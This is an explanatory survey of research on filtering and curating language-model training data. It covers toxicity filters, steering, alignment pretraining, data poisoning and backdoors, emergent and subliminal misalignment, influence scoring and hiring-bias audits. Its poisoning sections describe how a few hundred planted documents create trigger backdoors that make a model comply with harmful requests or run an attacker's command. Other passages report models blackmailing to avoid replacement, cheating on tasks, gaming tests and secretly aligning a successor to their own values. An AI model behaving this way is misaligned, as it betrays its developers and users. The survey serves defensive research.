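Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on filtered versions of it. They scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, which rates text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. The weakest filter removed documents that scored above 0.2 and kept 85% of the collection, while the strongest removed those above 0.05 and kept 22%.

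They also tried an output filter on the model whose training data they had not filtered. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and the filter returned the first one that a different classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it returned the least toxic of the four. They tested each system by having it continue every prompt 25 times and counting how often at least one continuation was toxic.

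| System | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 44% |
| Weakest data filter | 63% | 28% |
| Strongest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% |
| Strongest data filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |

The output filter beat even the strongest data filter, although the test should have favoured the models trained on filtered data. It scored the continuations with Perspective API, the same classifier that had filtered the training data.

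The strongest data filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Performance fell more on text by and about minority groups.

Human raters agreed that all the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored as very likely toxic to be harmless. A developer who kept filtering to lower the automatic score might therefore further reduce the model's ability without making it any more polite.

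Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity filters as part of a larger study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. Models trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, were the best at recognising it.

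Filtering also hurt performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. A filter that kept 61% of C4 lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average, while one that removed only the most toxic 2% left them almost unchanged. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss may come partly from having less training text. However, an inverse filter that removed 8% of the documents raised the scores by 1.7%, so having less text can't explain the whole loss.

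One reason may be that toxic text is often well written. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source Longpre and colleagues examined, but they also scored highly for quality. When the researchers left books out of another collection, the Pile, their measure of toxic output fell by 6.2% and their measure of toxicity recognition fell by 1.3%.

Developers still delete some toxic text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content and unnecessary personal data before pretraining, then doing separate safety post-training. The model's developers plan to add filters for individual harms later.

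### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested conditional pretraining, a way to keep bad text in the training data without teaching the model to imitate it by default. The developer labels the training text according to a score, and the model learns which kind of text follows each label. When the model is later used, the developer puts the label for good text in front of whatever it has to continue. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), models with around 100 million parameters produced less toxic text with this method than with fine-tuning.

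In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested labels written in plain words, such as "This is a toxic post", on a model with about 1 billion parameters. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, the model's output had an average toxicity of 19 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 41 for an ordinary model. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences from the web, labelling hardly helped (30 compared with 31). The labels also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

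### Why toxic data can make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues instead proposed adding toxic text without labels and relying on post-training to suppress the toxicity. Earlier research had found that post-training tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text without removing them. They reasoned that if the toxicity stays in the model anyway, having the model represent it clearly might help.

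A language model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it for a concept i as

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

where v<sub>i</sub> is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, and j runs over all the other concepts. The measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the overlap between toxicity and medicine is 0.8. Shifting the activations one unit away from toxicity then also shifts them 0.8 units away from medicine, which could make the model worse at medical text. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large.

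The researchers first studied entanglement in a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features with few examples in the training data were unusually entangled with others. As the researchers added examples of those features, the entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. This suggested that a model trained on clean text might represent toxicity in a badly entangled way because the text contained so few examples of it.

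They then trained versions of a real language model, Olmo-1B, on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussions. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

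To see how well the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on none. But the model trained on toxic data had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and these heads are the most useful for controlling its output.

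The main method of control was steering, in which the developer shifts the activations of selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues steered the 30 most useful heads. They also tried an instruction to be respectful and two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% toxic data. Lower numbers are better throughout, and the prediction error measures how much ability the model loses under each treatment.

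| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Prediction error, clean data | Prediction error, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
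| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit was largest when around 10% of the training data was toxic and shrank beyond that.

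The steering results look better than they are, because the same steering strength did more damage to the model with toxic data. It is fairer to compare settings that gave similar prediction error, such as medium steering of the model with toxic data (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At these settings, the model with toxic data was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

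The results with direct preference optimization (DPO) are stronger evidence for including toxic text in the training data. After DPO, the model trained with toxic text was less than half as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the model trained without it, and their prediction errors were almost the same. Including toxic text helped only slightly when the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning instead.

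Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful prompts. Without steering, it succeeded at similar rates on both models, more than 80% of the time. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained with toxic data. The difference is only 15 prompts, so it could be due to chance.

The paper calls its results a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is too strong a claim for experiments on one small model and one unusual forum. The clean model's training data also contained some toxic text. Welbl and colleagues cite 0.6% as the share of C4 documents with a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The results suggest that developers shouldn't assume less toxic text is always better, but the best amount for a much larger model could be very different.

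### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Maini and colleagues studied what developers should replace harmful text with once they find it, rather than adding raw toxic text. They used two classifiers to rate web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and kept the higher rating, because they preferred flagging harmless text to missing harmful text. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data.

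A language model rewrote text rated 1 to 3 to add context and explanations. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they happened. Text rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. The researchers also turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

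After the same kind of safety post-training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. To see whether the refusals would last, Maini and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
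| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone therefore made the model less robust. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models are worse at recognising toxicity. But the increase was only five percentage points, much smaller than the later improvements.

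Not all the improvements support this explanation either. The refusal dialogues directly teach the behaviour that the test measures, so they may help by giving the model more and earlier practice at refusing, regardless of what it learns about harm. Moral education reduced the success rate by about five points when added to the other ingredients, but the researchers added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how well it would work alone.

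Finally, Maini and colleagues labeled harmful passages by inserting a special marker at random places, so that the model learned to associate the marker with harm. When the finished model writes, the system considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. With all the methods combined, the success rate fell to 8.4%. When they introduced the marker only in post-training, about 30% of requests still succeeded, so the labels seem to work much better when they are included from the start of training.

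None of this noticeably affected general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. The effect on harmless requests is less clear, because the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects showed none.

*Deep Ignorance* tested some of these models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist further training on harmful material better than unfiltered ones, and some jailbreaks still worked. The models are therefore more robust to an ordinary customer's further training than to deliberate attempts to undo the safeguards.

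In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a label to limit what a model learns from bad examples in post-training. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, indicated by a special marker. The documents describe AI systems that may misbehave in this mode but behave normally everywhere else. The researchers then trained the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the marker in the system prompt, and tested it without the marker.

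The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents. It still learned harmless habits from the bad examples, such as answering in German. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the quarantine instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour. A simpler technique, which openly tells the model during post-training to give harmful advice, reduced risky advice further without the documents.

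Text that has nothing to do with safety may help too. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, noticed that chatbots assign unusually high probabilities to their own safe answers. They measured this with perplexity, which falls as the probability of each token rises. If every token has a probability of one quarter, for example, the perplexity is 4. The researchers rewrote ordinary answers to lower their perplexity while keeping the answers readable and helpful.

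Liu and colleagues then trained existing chatbots on question-and-answer data in which 5% of the examples were harmful. For Llama 3 8B, adding an equal amount of rewritten text cut the attack success rate from 81.5% to 23.5% in one test. They call this pre-training, although the chatbots had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The result shows that added text can help protect those refusals, but the experiment didn't test whether it would help a model learning from scratch.

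### Withholding knowledge and changing behaviour

Filtering biology text worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, even though filtering toxic text can make a model less robust. The researchers speculate that filtering works better on precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, than on propensities, or general tendencies. A model can be toxic or willing to help with harmful requests without any precise knowledge.

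A model trained only on polite text could probably still insult someone's intelligence by combining ordinary words such as "brain" and "potato". It couldn't work out the right temperature for a chemical reaction in the same way.

Welbl and colleagues removed 78% of their training documents, but their model still wrote something toxic for 41% of toxic prompts. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 10% of the documents, and the model's biology scores fell to the level of guessing on one test. The contrast is large, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison.

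However, Welbl and colleagues' filter cut toxicity by more than half, so filtering can also change a tendency. Their models had no post-training, whereas the models in the other two experiments did. A developer who releases a model straight after pretraining may therefore benefit from a toxicity filter that would be useless or harmful in a chatbot that has had post-training.

The distinction is also blurred, because good behaviour depends partly on knowledge. A model has to recognise an insult or a harmful request before it can reliably avoid or refuse it. Longpre and colleagues showed that toxicity filters weaken this recognition. A filter can therefore remove knowledge the model needs to behave well and still leave it able to behave badly.

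But a model doesn't always need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford's model with almost no medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, probably because those questions were easy to distinguish from the text it was trained on. This is less likely to work for toxicity, since most insults consist of words that also appear in harmless text.

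A direct test would remove dangerous facts from one copy of the training data and toxic text from another, train a model on each, and give both models the same post-training and attacks. None of these studies did that, so differences in models, filters and tests may explain part of the contrast.

### How training text about AI affects a model's conduct

A model also learns from its training text how AI systems tend to behave. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model that learns to act as an AI assistant might copy these systems. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that conflict with what its developers intended.

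Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile artificial minds such as HAL 9000, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents showed AI systems misbehaving, and the other's showed them facing similar temptations and behaving well. These documents included news articles, research papers, stories and film summaries.

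The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write documents.

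| Model | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would be wrong half the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% don't show that a model has a bias toward misbehaving. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weak, because those examples had no effect on the textbook questions. Good examples had a much larger effect, which appears on both sets of questions.

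Removing discussion of AI also helped, so filtering changed a tendency in this case too. But adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model's training data contained hardly any descriptions of AI systems in high-stakes situations, whereas the good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Maini and colleagues' rewritten text similarly presents harmful subjects alongside reasons to avoid harm.

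Post-training reduced the difference but didn't remove it. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may have the same cause as Li and colleagues' results, namely that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target.

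A developer doesn't need to repeat all of pretraining to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in a short extra stage at the end, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they included the examples throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The effects of early training may also return later. A forum post on the same project, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that further training on harmless data weakened the effects of post-training, so models moved back towards their earlier behaviour. Models that had learned only from positive text about AI became better behaved, while those given extra negative text became worse. However, the positive text did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour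 starts to misbehave more widely.

A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it has a task to complete. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tried a partial replication with more realistic tests in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents to train one version on the good examples and another on the bad ones. A third version got neither. The researchers then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, without any safety training.

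On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and all three made far fewer bad choices than the original models. In tests based on conversations, the versions with good and bad examples did not differ consistently. The version with good examples was less likely to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the version with bad examples showed more concern for human well-being in difficult decisions. Both did at least as well as the version with neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may matter more than whether the AI systems in them behave well.

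When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could solve only by cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly. The replication used only the documents from the late stage of training, so it did not test whether using more documents or introducing them earlier would have a larger effect.

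## Can harmful training data get past the screening?

A data filter classifies a document by its text, just as a prompt filter classifies a user's request. It can miss a few bad documents, keep text that looks harmless but makes the model behave worse, or pass documents that are harmless separately but harmful together. Biology filters miss some documents by accident. An attacker can also plant bad documents, which is called data poisoning.

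### A few hundred poisoned documents

Poisoning often aims to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in the prompt. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a very large model, that would be an impractical amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model,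 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This is a problem for any filter that lets a small share of documents through. If an attacker got 12,500 poisoned documents into a collection of 410 million, they would make up about one in 33,000. A filter that caught 98% of them, as the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist did with biology text, would still leave 250.

However, Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of behaviour in pretraining. Besides teaching models to produce gibberish, they taught one to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training. They planted a more dangerous one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.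 The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

An attack's success can depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post about a different fine-tuning attack, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found that model size can matter too. Among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more easily.

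A newer experiment suggests that post-training may not remove a backdoor. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that researchers at two American universities and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model still produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of tests with the trigger. But the researchers ran each test 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 8% per run would be enough to produce that figure. The poisoned share was also about 600 times the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents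 can create such a lasting backdoor.

### When harmless-looking data changes a model's behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

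The effect requires bad answers, since models trained on secure code or correct advice did not become misaligned. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that Betley's models stayed normal even when trained on insecure code, if the training prompts said the code was for educational purposes. Wang and colleagues think the training strengthens a "toxic persona" that the model already learned in pretraining. They found a matching feature in the model's activations, and strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced the misalignment.

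A company could misalign a model by accident, with no attacker involved, if it fine-tuned the model on code it didn't know was flawed. But most of the data in these experiments came from language models that researchers had told to give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people and saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

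Some of this data is also easy to detect. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, labelled the bad advice as unsafe. Subtle mistakes should be harder to catch, and in Wang and colleagues' tests they caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which training data that had passed safety screening still made a small model misaligned.

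A filter that looks for harmful content won't catch all the training data that weakens a model's refusals, because even correct, harmless answers can have that effect. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on 100 harmless examples they had selected, many of them lists or mathematics questions. The attack success rate rose to over 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

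### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is even harder to screen for. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love cats might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

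Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting as copies of the same model. Each number the teacher writes depends slightly on all its parameters, including those that changed when it acquired the preference. Training the student to imitate the numbers moves the student's parameters in a similar direction, so it acquires some of the preference too. In their experiments, the effect did not appear between models that started from different random parameters.

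*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared starting point is necessary. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer without one. When the teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were pretrained on their data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points.

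Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired a backdoor and a tendency to hack in agentic tasks, although the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), filtering out 15–20% of the samples did not reduce the misalignment a student acquired from its teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that ordinary prose can also carry a preference. A teacher's paraphrases increased students' preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18 points when the text contradicted it.

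A word blocklist did no better in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026). The researchers excluded blocklisted words from what the student model learned, but the model still became at least a thousand times as likely to produce five toxic words on the list.

These subliminal learning experiments all involved fine-tuning. Even without an attacker, a developer could pass on an unwanted trait by using one of its own models to write training data for the next.

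### When clean data makes poison stronger

Training a model on a suspicious dataset and checking whether anything goes wrong can miss a problem in the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

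In the first dataset, every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student can't tell which of them goes with the trait. It mostly associates the trait with the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, so the student learns to associate the trait with Michael instead. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

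L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q·n<sub>c</sub>))

L is the share of the trait that appears when the prompt contains the name, n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 76% by shrinking the last term from 30 to 0.015. Adding unrelated text, with q = 0, leaves L at about 3%.

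The constants were not measured, so the close match with the real figures is not strong evidence for the formula. But the experiments support the conditions the formula implies. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, and it appeared only with about 500 or more poisoned examples.

The effect also occurred with misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant gaming its tests, each with a system prompt that asked it to do so. Developers sometimes use such prompts to keep a model from learning the bad behaviour more generally. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers, the rate rose to 15.7%.

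Clarke and colleagues built all the datasets themselves, used small models and didn't test pretraining. An attacker could exploit the effect, but it might also happen by accident if a developer combined training data from several models and only one of them had an unwanted trait.

### Tracing where the data came from

Training text may contain no visible sign of a problem, so a developer can check its source instead. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each piece of text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Tang and colleagues' results partly support this, because a developer who knows the source can avoid training a model on text from a closely related model, since traits transfer most strongly between such models. But testing the source model isn't always enough to predict what it will pass on. In one of their comparisons, changing how the source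 model's training documents expressed a preference strengthened that preference in the source model, but the models trained on its text picked up less of it.

Web text is harder to trace, and even a reputable source can contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing templates and tags that identify the source before mixing datasets, since these could act as triggers.

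### Testing the trained model

A developer can also test the trained model instead of inspecting its data. This works fairly well for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned models from normal ones by the activity of the toxic persona feature, sometimes before the models' answers showed a problem. The model trained on insecure code was also easy to repair, and it stopped giving misaligned answers after about 200 harmless training examples.

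Backdoors are much harder to find because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. Under a normal system prompt, Clarke and colleagues' model with the 15.7% rate gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, about the same as before training. A prompt that resembled the trigger raised this to 9.5%, so testers who try many kinds of prompt have some chance of noticing the backdoor.

Switching off an unknown backdoor is also difficult. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 forum post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by steering their activations with a general-purpose probe, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. Steering based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

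### Measuring each example's influence

A third approach estimates how training on an example would change the model. Training changes the parameters slightly, in a direction given by the example's gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The developer also computes the gradient for a set of harmful answers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score. In a model with two parameters, an example with gradient (2, 1) and a harmful answer with gradient (3, −1) give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A high score means that training on the example would make the model more likely to give the harmful answers, whatever the example looks like.

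Reddy and colleagues made this method fast enough to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight chips. They removed the 20% with the highest influence scores and trained small models on the rest. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of one automated jailbreak fell from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe lowered it only to 47.3%. Filtering by influence score also improved Llama and Olmo models more than filtering by the language model's judgments, and general ability changed little.

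The removed examples had no obvious connection to harm. Many of the mathematics ones, for instance, contained error messages from failed programs. No attacker had planted the examples, so removing them addresses accidental damage to a model's refusals. But more than a third of the jailbreaks still worked on the Qwen model.

Paulo and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit when they filtered training data to reduce emergent misalignment. Removing the most influential 20% of the bad career advice reduced misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing a random 20% made almost no difference. The remaining advice was still harmful, and in another test 5% of the bad examples caused about as much misalignment as the whole set. The influence scores also worked best on the model used to calculate them.

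Influence scores require the developer to know what kind of harm to look for. Reddy and colleagues compared Tulu 3 with 43,469 examples of unsafe answers, but a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no examples of what it does. Reddy and colleagues also scored each training example separately, so their method could miss data like Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which have an effect only after the developer adds clean ones.

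## Which of these methods reduces bias, and whom do they disadvantage?

Bias is harder to filter than a recipe for a poisonous gas, because it often shows only when someone compares many answers.

### Two groups of identical applicants

Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to decide whom to interview, and a tester gives it 1,000 pairs of résumés. The résumés in each pair are identical except for the names, one of which suggests group A and the other group B. The chatbot accepts both applicants in 300 pairs and rejects both in 640. It accepts only the group A applicant in 40 pairs and only the group B applicant in 20. Group A's interview rate is 34%, and group B's is 32%.

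The model answers only yes or no about each applicant, and either answer would be reasonable for a borderline one. An output filter therefore has no wording to block, and a patch that reversed one unfair rejection would leave the others in place.

All the evidence of bias comes from the 60 pairs with different decisions. If names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur less than 2% of the time. With only 100 pairs and a split of 4 to 2, the gap would still be two percentage points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. Detecting a small bias therefore takes many comparisons.

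*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, using real advertisements for entry-level jobs and 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points when measured as a share of all pairs. An earlier experiment with fictitious applications to large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

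None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The table shows five of the 14 models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black, in percentage points | Male minus female, in percentage points |
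|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models too far from the patterns in their training text and later brought them closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training, and they tested only one model from 2023. The correction could also be larger than the original bias. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points.

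Another audit found a bias in the opposite direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, most of them a few years old, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by an average of 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions.

The two audits may disagree partly because they measured different decisions. They also signalled gender differently. Keita and colleagues used stereotyped descriptions as well as names and pronouns, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptions.

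Deleting names before the model reads the résumé is a limited remedy because it leaves male-sounding descriptions in place, and these raised the estimates in every combination of model and role in the smaller test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also found that some models scored résumés lower when they included names, while others scored them higher. Telling the model to be fair doesn't reliably help either. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

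### Whose writing do data filters remove?

Filters can also treat groups unequally. Google used a blocklist of obscene words to filter C4, the web collection used to train the language model T5. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this step. They found that the blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and 32% of documents in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% for English associated with White Americans.

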